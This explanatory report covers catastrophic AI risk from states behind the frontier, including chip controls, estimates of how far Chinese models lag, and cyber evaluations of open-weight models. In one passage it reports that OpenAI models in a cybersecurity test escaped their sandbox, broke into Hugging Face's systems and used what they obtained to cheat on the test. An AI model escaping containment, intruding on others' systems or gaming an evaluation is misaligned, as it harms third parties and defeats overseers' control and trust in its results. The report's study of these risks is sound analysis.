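# Catastrophic AI risk from states behind the frontier, and agreements between rivals to limit computing power

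## Leaders, followers and the dangers at issue

Companies in the United States build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Companies in China produce comparable models some months later, and developers in most other countries trail well behind both. New and dangerous abilities tend to appear first in the leading models, so governments that worry about a catastrophe from advanced AI have good reason to watch them. But developers that trail may eventually build models as capable as the ones that first caused concern. This raises the questions of what a state behind the frontier could do with such a model, or fail to prevent, and whether rival states can lower the risk by limiting computing power, either by denying it to each other or by agreeing to use less of it.

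The frontier means the most capable AI models at a given time. The leader is the state whose developers have these models, and a follower is a state whose developers are behind. Private companies build nearly all of the models, but the terms refer to states because states pass export rules, sign treaties and admit inspectors. A government does not automatically know what models its own companies have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, notes that outsiders have little insight into models that companies use only internally.

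### How a frontier model is made

Current AI models are networks of simple processing units, and a model's abilities depend on the strengths of the connections between them. These strengths are numbers called weights, and training finds good values for them.

Developers begin by collecting and cleaning data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they pass billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is not yet a good product. In post-training, developers show the model good answers, or reward it for outputs that people prefer or that a computer can check, such as the solution to a maths problem or a program that runs. They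 then add software to filter out harmful requests, and give the model tools for browsing the web or operating a computer so that it can work through a long task as an "agent" with little supervision.

Running a finished model, called inference, also takes chips. Until recently most progress came from larger training runs, but more of it now comes from post-training and from "reasoning" systems, which use extra computing power to work through intermediate steps before they answer. A state's stock of chips therefore affects how good a model it can train, how many copies it can run and how long each copy can work on a problem. A state that obtains somebody else's finished model doesn't have to train it but still needs chips to run it.

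Two common ways to avoid most of that cost are using an open-weight model and distillation. An open-weight model's weights can be downloaded by anyone. Its developer cannot recall it, users can remove its safeguards more easily, and what they do with it may go unmonitored. Distillation means training one model (the "student") on the outputs of another (the "teacher"), which gives the student much of the teacher's ability at far lower cost. Because distillation needs a stronger model to copy from, it cannot by itself advance the frontier.

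### Why states count chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute. Producing and combining them requires skilled people. Algorithms here include training methods and network design. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, and it depends on the number of chips, their speed and how long they run.

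The computing used in a training run is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic operation by a computer. If a developer runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run totals about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer with a tenth of the chips could reach the same total in 900 days, so the first effect of a chip shortage is delay.

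Raw FLOP are only part of the story, because methods improve. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a fixed score on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, every nine months, as Heim and Pilz report in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*. That figure is history, and it is about images, but it shows how the sum works. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the gains from better training methods:

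effective compute = FLOP used × gain in efficiency since a reference date

At the ImageNet pace, algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, so a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP after eighteen months achieves as much as a run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have at the start. Hardware also gets cheaper. Together, the two trends cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

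Although methods matter, governments focus on chips, mostly because chips are easier to control. A training method fits into a paper or an engineer's head, and anyone with access to data or weights can copy them. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why compute is easier to govern. Large-scale AI needs thousands of chips in buildings that draw a great deal of power, which makes it detectable. Sellers can refuse to supply chips. Officials can measure and report quantities of computing power. Finally, very few firms make the chips. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The report puts the world's total AI computing power at 17.1 million "H100-equivalents", a common measure based on an Nvidia chip.

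Governments can set a licensing threshold for computing power, which is hard to imagine for good ideas. For example, a rule that the US Commerce Department issued in November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than a small cluster. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts that threshold at roughly 760 H100s.

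Sastry and colleagues concede that the approach has weaknesses. Better algorithms lower the compute that a given capability requires, so a fixed limit becomes less effective over the years. Limits on chips work best for large general-purpose models, but some dangerous models are small and need little compute to train. Heim and Pilz mention specialised models that predict how viral proteins interact with a host, which could help a weapons programme. Developers are also learning to spread a training run over several sites, which makes them less dependent on one large data centre.

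### Three groups of states

The United States leads in AI, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and most of the hardware. In *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of data, the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. That leaves less than a fifth for all other countries.

China is the close follower. Its developers include technology giants such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Their best models are roughly six months behind the best American ones, according to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes research and advice on global risks. The Chinese models run on both Chinese chips and American ones, which Chinese firms buy, smuggle or rent in data centres abroad. Most of these developers publish the weights of their best models.

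Followers also gain some of their speed from the leader's work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares this to "drafting" in cycling, where the rider behind meets less wind. Chinese laboratories can distil American models, adopt methods that American laboratories have already shown to work, and buy specialised training data months later at a fraction of the price.

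Every other state belongs in a third, mixed group, far behind. Epoch AI found that Germany, Japan and France, which used to be prominent in high-performance computing, had only marginal shares of the world's AI clusters in May 2025. Some states in this group have developers with their own models, such as the United Arab Emirates, whose Falcon models centre on Arabic and regional uses, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*. Others build on foreign work. Japan's Sakana AI claims that its Fugu Ultra performs at the level of Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, and builds it by using American laboratories' models as interchangeable parts. A state can also have a great many chips on its soil without having a frontier developer, as Malaysia does, because much of the computing power that Chinese firms rent is in Malaysia and Singapore.

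These states' rank matters less than what they depend on. A government that uses an American model over the internet may be working very near the frontier, but the supplier can monitor its account and close it. Companies that rent out chips can do the same. A supplier can't take back weights that a state has already downloaded, and the best of these may come from China, only months behind the frontier. So a state that is far behind as a developer may be much closer to the frontier as a user, provided it has the chips to run what it downloads.

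### Three dangers, and what each depends on

Being behind reduces some of the dangers a developer poses but hardly affects others. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) illustrate why in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, using three imaginary developers with large, medium and small budgets. Training gets cheaper for all of them. At time 1, the developer with the largest budget acquires some capability, X. By time 2, the medium-budget developer can afford X too, but the largest has moved on to a better capability, Y. The model is deliberately simple, giving every developer the same methods and a constant budget. Its main point, that a developer can acquire X without overtaking anyone, still holds under many complications.

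A danger threshold is a level of capability at which a model could contribute to mass harm, even if others have better models. Two of the three dangers at issue depend mainly on such a threshold.

One danger is deliberate misuse, by a state or by someone who steals, buys or downloads its model. The usual fears are attacks on critical computer systems and help with biological or chemical weapons. How capable a model must be to make a particular harm feasible depends on who is using it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an actor as already having some of the money, expertise, materials and equipment it needs. AI can supply some of what is missing. A state laboratory that lacks only a few skills may therefore be able to cause the harm with a model that would leave a novice far short. A rival's better model does not change the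 threshold for a given actor.

Heim and Pilz point out that leaders may use their better models to build protection against a capability before it spreads, for example by finding and repairing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They doubt that this works in every field. In biotechnology, attackers may keep the advantage even against defenders with better models, so a long lead is worth much less there.

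People can lose control of AI without anyone intending harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Based on evidence from before December 2025, it judged that systems at the time lacked the capabilities for this. That judgment already looks dated. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. CSIS treats the episode as an early case of dangerous capability and loss of control occurring together. It fell well short of the permanent loss in the report's definition, but nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face.

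This danger also has a threshold, which depends on how capable the system is relative to how well its operators contain it. The leader will normally reach it first, as OpenAI did. A follower that gets there later faces the same problem, and a rival's better model does not improve the follower's containment. According to 80,000 Hours, people should expect whatever worries them about the most powerful American AI to come from China about six months later.

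The remaining danger is that a military or cyber advantage sets off a crisis, and it depends almost entirely on where a state stands relative to its rival. An AI system that plans operations or breaks into networks gives a state an edge only if its rival lacks an equally good one. Heim and Pilz observe that a small lead in performance can bring outsized rewards in zero-sum contests. Their examples are chess, trading and law, so extending the point to armed rivalry is an inference, though a natural one. A state that expects to fall further behind may prefer to act early, while a state that believes it is ahead may take risks it would otherwise avoid. Speed makes both tendencies worse. CSIS asks whether human judgment stays meaningful when AI sets priorities among threats, generates options and shortens the time for decisions. The case for this danger rests more on reasoning than on incidents.

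The risk from a state behind the frontier also depends on which rival it faces. A state far behind the United States is unlikely to gain an AI advantage over it, but might well gain one over a neighbour. A government can start a crisis by acting on a mistaken fear of losing. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by Qian, argues that Americans keep describing China as catching up, although evaluations over the past year have consistently put its models behind.

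A measure that reduces one danger can increase another. If the leader cuts off a follower's chips, the follower reaches the danger threshold later, which helps against misuse and loss of control there. But the same measure widens the leader's advantage and gives the follower more reason for alarm. Pacing, the deliberate slowing of frontier development, gives the leader more time to make its own systems safe but may shrink its lead. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. The question at least makes sense for a threshold danger, since one can ask how many months remain before a follower crosses the threshold and what defenders could do in that time, but in a contest over relative power it is hard to see why any lead would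 feel like enough.

An analyst or negotiator therefore has to specify the danger, then answer three questions in order. The first is whether the state could cross the relevant threshold or gain the relevant advantage with the models it can build, copy or download. If it could, the second is when that might happen, given the state's supply of chips, what it borrows from the leader and how fast the leader advances. The third is what rivals could agree to limit before then, on terms that each could check.

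## Measuring how far behind a developer is

Whether a state can cross a danger threshold depends first on how good its models are, which analysts usually express in months behind the frontier. They choose tests, combine the results into one score per model, find the date when the frontier reached the follower's score, and count the months since. Estimates of China's gap in 2026 range from a few weeks to nine months, and much of that spread comes from the choices analysts make at each step.

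### From test scores to months

In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, on nine sets of tasks, known as benchmarks. They covered cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The tasks included solving olympiad problems and rewriting a program in another language.

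A plain average of the nine results would treat a point on an easy test like a point on a hard one. CAISI instead adapted item response theory, which psychologists use to compare students who answer exam questions of varying difficulty. Here the models are the students and the tasks are the questions. Each model *i* has an unknown capability θᵢ, each task *j* has an unknown difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

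pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a task solves it half the time. A computer finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI gave each of the five domains equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain.

The odds of success are p / (1 − p), so a model that succeeds 75% of the time has odds of three to one. Under the formula above, the odds equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in capability. CAISI converts capability into points similar to chess Elo ratings, and every 200 points triple the odds. A later report, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), describes the scale as a factor of ten for every 400 points, or about 3.2 for every 200,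 so a lead of D points multiplies the odds by 10^(D/400).

The table applies this to CAISI's scores. The last two columns give each model's chance of solving a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, and a harder one that V4 Pro solves one time in ten.

| Model | Score | Odds relative to V4 Pro | Chance on the easier task | Chance on the harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 1260 ± 28 | 14 times | 93% | 61% |
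| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 999 ± 27 | 3.1 times | 76% | 26% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 | 1 | 50% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 mini (OpenAI) | 749 ± 46 | 0.75 times | 43% | 8% |

V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap American model, are too close to rank because their margins of error overlap. The ratios apply to one task at a time. Whole benchmarks mix tasks that both models solve easily with tasks that neither can do, so the contrast between overall scores is smaller. On the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, for example, GPT-5.5 solved 79% and V4 Pro 46%, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a puzzle were about four times V4 Pro's.

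To convert points into months, CAISI plotted the best American and Chinese models by release date and drew a straight trend line for each country. This larger comparison used 35 models and 16 benchmarks. V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American line and performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025.

### Looking back and looking ahead

CAISI's eight-month figure is a backward-looking gap, which measures how long ago the frontier was where the follower is now. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower needs to reach today's frontier. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that people usually mean the backward-looking gap, because the forward-looking gap is a forecast. That forecast depends on the chips, staff and methods the follower will have.

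Suppose the leader's best model scores 160 on some index and the follower's best scores 153. If the leader has been gaining 14 points a year, it had 153 points six months ago, so the backward-looking gap is six months, however fast the follower is improving. If the follower also gains 14 points a year, it will reach 160 in six months and the two gaps are equal. At 10 points a year it needs more than eight months, and at 21 points it needs four.

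A realistic pace for the leader is 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI found that the frontier has advanced at that rate since September 2024.

For a threshold danger, the forward-looking gap is the more useful of the two because it is roughly how long defenders have to prepare after the leader gains a dangerous capability and before the follower does.

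### Estimates of China's gap

Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score on each day since 2023 and counts back to the last date when the best American score was no higher. Scores within one point of each other count as equal. In mid-December 2025, for instance, the best Chinese score was 145.3, from Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The best American score was last that low just before OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, so the gap was eight months. From 2023 to December 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4.

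Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones, which is a rough guide to China because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. It put the gap at three months in October 2025 and four months for January to May 2026, but the later figure depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch treated an open model as level with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of resampled datasets, so a statistical tie was enough. For the same models over the same five months, the gap is six months if the open model must have the higher score. It is almost seven months if the average score difference of eight points is converted to time at 14 points a year.

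The claim that China had caught up dates from July 2026, when Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena. The company Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third on its own index, behind those two models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, then wrote that the gap had closed to "a matter of weeks", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. He was more cautious in an interview with Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, saying "I don’t think anybody truly knows what’s going on".

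The claim was true on one index and false on another. On each, scaling01 measured K3's lag by the ages of the American models that scored just above and below it. On the Artificial Analysis index, these were Claude Opus 4.8, which was 49 days old, and Fable 5, which was 37 days old, so the gap was 1.2 to 1.6 months. On Epoch's index, where K3 had a provisional score of 155.5, they were two OpenAI models from February and March, and the gap was 4.4 to 5.3 months. Trend lines through each country's best models, which smooth out the jumps between releases, gave a gap of 6.1 months.

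Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, so scaling01 regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness. Moonshot's own results had a similar slant, since 24 of the 35 benchmarks it published tested vision or agent work and none tested cyber or biology. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model. K3's strength on common tasks is weak evidence that China had reached the frontier generally. K3 also lost its high ranking, dropping to ninth by September as American companies released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

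The projected gap was longer. Based on the trend in Chinese scores, scaling01 projected that a Chinese model would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, with a 90% band from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. The article's figure of 11 months is the time from the launch of Mythos Preview in April 2026. The wait is just under eight months if measured from K3's announcement in July.

Later estimates are mostly higher than the July claims. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November 2026 that in September Mozilla had put open-weight models three to six months behind, and that Epoch had found a gap of six to seven months between the Chinese GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. The article's own figure of up to nine months is a projection that assumes tighter chip rules and better defences against distillation will slow Chinese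 developers. In December, 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* put the gap at six and a half months across dozens of tests.

| Source | Date of data or claim | Comparison | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese and US models, daily average | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro against US trend | about 8 |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
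| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 on Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3, or 6.1 by trend |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Open-weight models and the frontier | 3 to 6 |
| Tom's Hardware | November 2026 | Projection for Chinese models | up to 9 |
| 80,000 Hours | December 2026 | Best Chinese models, dozens of tests | 6.5 |

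### A developer outside the two leading countries

The same method gives a less precise answer for Mistral AI, a French company. Its Mistral Medium 3 came out on 7 May 2025 and scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's o1-mini had taken the frontier past that level on 12 September 2024, with a score of 136.6 in a later edition of the index. Mistral was therefore about eight months behind. But the margin of error on its score runs from 124.9 to 136.5, and the lower end is roughly GPT-4's level in March 2023.

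Mistral Medium 3 also scored over four points lower than DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model released more than three months earlier. A French ministry that wanted to run a model on its own computers could have downloaded a better one from China.

### Where the measurement goes wrong

Developers can train for the test. The Interconnects newsletter article *GLM-5.3* says that many companies buy data on the benchmarks where they are behind, and that this is normal across the industry. The article considers the GLM-5.3 model's scores genuine but expects it to be good at a narrower range of work than the leading American models. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark suspects the same of Kimi K3, which he finds brittle in places. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor, so his impression should count for less than test results. But Epoch AI provides some independent support for it, reporting evidence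 that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, where developers can't prepare for the questions.

Private tests partly solve this problem, but outsiders can't check them. This matters a great deal for CAISI's result because V4 Pro was within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5 on six of the nine benchmarks, but 33 to 39 points behind on the other three. One of those three is ARC-AGI-2, whose questions are not public. CAISI built the other two, one of them from publicly available hacking challenges. DeepSeek's report, which features none of the three, puts V4 Pro level with American models that were about two months old. Readers who worry more about tuning than about unpublished tests will lean towards CAISI's figure over DeepSeek's.

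CAISI took precautions against careless testing and against picking tests that would make a Chinese model look bad. It committed to the set of benchmarks before seeing the results. It reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond, a science test, to rule out a faulty set-up, and it held budgets and supporting software constant across models. These steps answer both suspicions fairly well, but outsiders still cannot repeat the private tests, and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on the cyber benchmark from only a sample of its tasks.

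Another objection is that CAISI picked the wrong model. One reader complained in enraged_camel's forum thread, *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, that the comparison left out GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6. A forum comment is weak authority, but the point can be tested. Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. The American frontier had passed that level five months earlier, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. CAISI calls V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it has evaluated, and elsewhere in the same report calls it the most capable Chinese model to date in the domains it tested. If K2.6 was better in those domains, the second statement would be wrong, though the first would still hold, and eight months would be too high an estimate of how far behind China is.

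Most estimates of the gap count from public release, so they understate it when leading developers hold models back, as they sometimes do. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead to account for such delays, a personal estimate that assumes Chinese developers tend to release their models quickly. Chinese developers sometimes wait too, and Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the risk of cyberattacks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

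A single score also hides differences between domains. In late 2025 CAISI (2025) tested Kimi K2 Thinking, then the best Chinese model. It scored 93.1% on a mathematics competition, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8%, but it solved only 40% of Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. Anthropic's Opus 4, an older model, also did better on Cybench. Kimi K3 likewise did much worse on cyber tests than its general ranking suggested. A general index could badly mislead an analyst worried about cyberattacks, and a maths test could mislead them even more.

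Small differences near the top of a test are hard to interpret as well. In October 2026, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, against 83.4 for Anthropic's model. Converting that gap into months requires knowing when an American model first scored 81.1. On an easy test, even a three-point rise from 96% to 99% roughly quadruples the odds of success.

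The index can change. In August 2026, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index and Claude Opus 5 scored 63, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. By late November, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware. American models had improved, but Artificial Analysis had also added tests on which Chinese models did worse, so the change from three points to 18 does not show that the gap grew sixfold.

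Smaller revisions to an index can also change the measured gap. In the December 2025 edition of Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek-V3.2 was 2.2 points below o3. In the May 2026 edition it was 0.8 points below, although neither model had changed. Under the December rule, a difference that small would have made the two models equal and shortened China's gap.

### The range to report

At the end of 2026, a reasonable estimate is that the best public Chinese models are about six to seven months behind the best public American ones on broad sets of tests, with a plausible range of four to nine months. Epoch's more lenient rule and the lower estimate for Kimi K3 support the bottom of that range. CAISI's result supports the top, as does adding two months to Epoch's average to account for models that American companies hold back. The estimate of "a matter of weeks" is outside the range because it comes from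 results on everyday tasks in July 2026.

The analyst should give the forward-looking gap separately. Based on the trend in Epoch's index, it was nearly eight months in July 2026, give or take several months, and it will be longer if the new chip rules slow Chinese developers. The May 2025 figure for Mistral is too old and too uncertain to support a current estimate. For a particular danger, such as a cyberattack, the analyst should use tests of that capability before relying on any general index.

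## Deciding whether a developer behind the frontier can cause a catastrophe

A developer six months behind the frontier can still build a dangerous model. If the leader crossed a danger threshold a year ago, the follower has probably crossed it too, but if the leader crossed it last month, defenders may have several months to prepare. An analyst therefore needs to know when the leader crossed the threshold and whether the follower could cross it sooner than its overall lag suggests.

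### Crossing the same threshold later

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown express a model's performance *p* as a function of *i*, the money its developer spends on training compute:

p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

The function fₕ converts dollars into computing operations and improves as chips get cheaper. The function fₐ converts operations into performance and improves as training methods get better. An improvement in either has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, so the biggest spenders reach capabilities nobody had before.

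Some invented numbers for the three developers described earlier show the two effects together. Suppose that a model at the danger threshold costs $2 billion to train today, and that the cost halves every six months. A developer with a fixed budget B then has to wait

waiting time = 6 months × log₂($2 billion / B)

The last two columns of the table show how much money would buy the same performance at today's prices.

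| Developer | Budget | Crosses the threshold after | Budget's worth after 2 years | Budget's worth after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $1 billion | 6 months | $16 billion | $1,024 billion |
| Medium | $125 million | 2 years | $2 billion | $128 billion |
| Small | $2 million | 5 years | $32 million | $2 billion |

The medium developer reaches the threshold after two years, when the large developer can already train a model worth eight times as much. After five years, all three developers can build the dangerous model.

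The large developer crosses 18 months before the medium one because its budget is eight times as big, and an eightfold fall in cost takes three halvings of six months each. If costs halved every three months, the interval would be nine months. With six-month halvings, if the large developer spent $2 billion today, it would cross the threshold immediately and the interval would grow to two years. The medium developer would still cross on the same date, so defenders would have longer to study the danger only because it would arrive sooner.

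Pilz, Heim and Brown point out that the largest investors have raised their spending fastest and publish less about their methods than they used to, which lengthens the time other developers need to catch up. A performance ceiling on a task shortens it, because once the leader reaches the ceiling, a better model is no more useful for that task. Even then, a leader with more chips can run more copies of its model for defence.

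### What defenders can do with the time

The interval is useful only if defenders know about the capability and can act on it. The best recent example is in cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without help. (An exploit is a program or technique that takes advantage of a software flaw.) Anthropic gave access only to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The defenders had a head start of between four and five months before the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar abilities, in August.

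Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in the case for restricted access, but their figures are specific enough to assess. On ExploitBench, a set of real flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). The difference could easily be chance.

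Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they have installed the fix, and a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this on the Firefox browser, whose developer, Mozilla, publishes fixes before it ships them to users. With about $1,000 of computing, GLM-5.3 worked backwards from the fixes to an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer, and it did so against six recent releases. Suppliers therefore have to deliver fixes quickly for thousands of newly discovered flaws, and a four-month head start is worth less to a supplier that takes three months to update its customers.

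In biology, where better models may not be enough to protect people, Pilz, Heim and Brown suggest controlling physical inputs instead, through checks on laboratory equipment and on orders for synthetic DNA. These checks work equally well whether the model came from the leading developer or one behind it, or was stolen.

### When the leader is not first

The expected order has generally held. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested models' cyber capabilities since 2023, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that closed models have always been the most capable. Nearly all of those models come from the leader's companies. But the argument for this order makes three assumptions, each of which can be wrong: that performance depends on money spent on compute, that everyone has the same methods, and that developers have only the models they train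 themselves.

A state that steals the weights of a frontier model crosses every capability threshold that the model has crossed as soon as it gets a copy running. If the victim doesn't notice the theft, defenders get no warning that their time to prepare has ended. A state far behind the frontier gains the most from theft, since its own developers might have needed years to reach the same thresholds.

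Specialised models weaken the link between how much a developer can spend and how dangerous its models can be. AlphaFold, an early protein-structure model, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, according to Pilz, Heim and Brown, roughly a thousandth of the compute for GPT-3, a general model of the same year. One of the chips in the earlier example, at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would finish that run in three days. A state with no frontier developer could therefore be the first to train a dangerous biological design tool, without appearing in any ranking of general models. A secret government model of any size would also be missing from those rankings.

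A follower might also discover a better training method and keep it secret. In the worked example, the medium developer would cross the threshold today, six months before the large one, if it had a private method that was 16 times as efficient. The record contains no evidence that a follower has done this for a general model, but ranking developers by budget would not reveal it in advance.

The leader can give up first place by pausing below the next threshold, though how fast followers would continue is a separate question. Even if the leader correctly judges that a certain kind of model is uncontrollable and refuses to deploy it, building one keeps getting cheaper for everyone else.

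Finally, a leader may cross a threshold without realising it. Developers can't test for every capability, and some are discovered only after the model is public. Defenders then get no extra time from the leader's head start, because they start preparing on the same day as attackers.

### Cyber capability in follower models

AISI first published an estimate of the gap in cyber ability between open-weight and closed models in July 2026. It gave both kinds of model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from work for someone with a technical background but little security knowledge to problems for an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, performed about as well as the best closed models from February at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a closed model that was five months older.

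AISI also ran the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. The attacker starts with some access to the network and must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. The overall gap was therefore four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI regards the network simulations as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. It also made no special effort to maximise the open-weight models' performance, so their true ability may be slightly higher.

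CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), an independent American evaluation, also puts the model's cyber ability level with that of Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. Its overall ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, so GLM-5.2 was four months behind on cyber and six months behind overall. Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Chinese model, had the opposite profile, doing well in mathematics but poorly on hacking tasks. Anyone who concluded from it that Chinese models are always weaker on cyber would have been wrong within a year.

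UK AISI and CAISI then jointly tested Kimi K3 on the same simulated network and on ExploitBench. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text it reads and writes) per attempt at the network.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Full attack completed | no figure given | 1 of 10 attempts | up to 7 of 10 attempts |
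| ExploitBench tasks ending in full control of the target program | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

The Decoder is the source for GLM-5.2's zero in the last row. ExploitBench also gives credit for partial progress, such as crashing the program or reading its memory. On that measure, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%.

Kimi K3's single success in ten attempts may matter more than the average. If attempts were independent, an attacker who ran it ten times would have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once, close to what the best American model achieved in one attempt. Repetition is also cheap. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But ten failures in a real network would probably alert someone, whereas the simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.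 Repetition also doesn't help if a model cannot do a step at all, which may explain why Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target program on ExploitBench.

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone instructed it to and gave it initial access. That makes it a serious tool for crime, but one well short of causing a catastrophe. AISI had cautioned that its July result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April, a question that GLM-5.3 largely settled in August.

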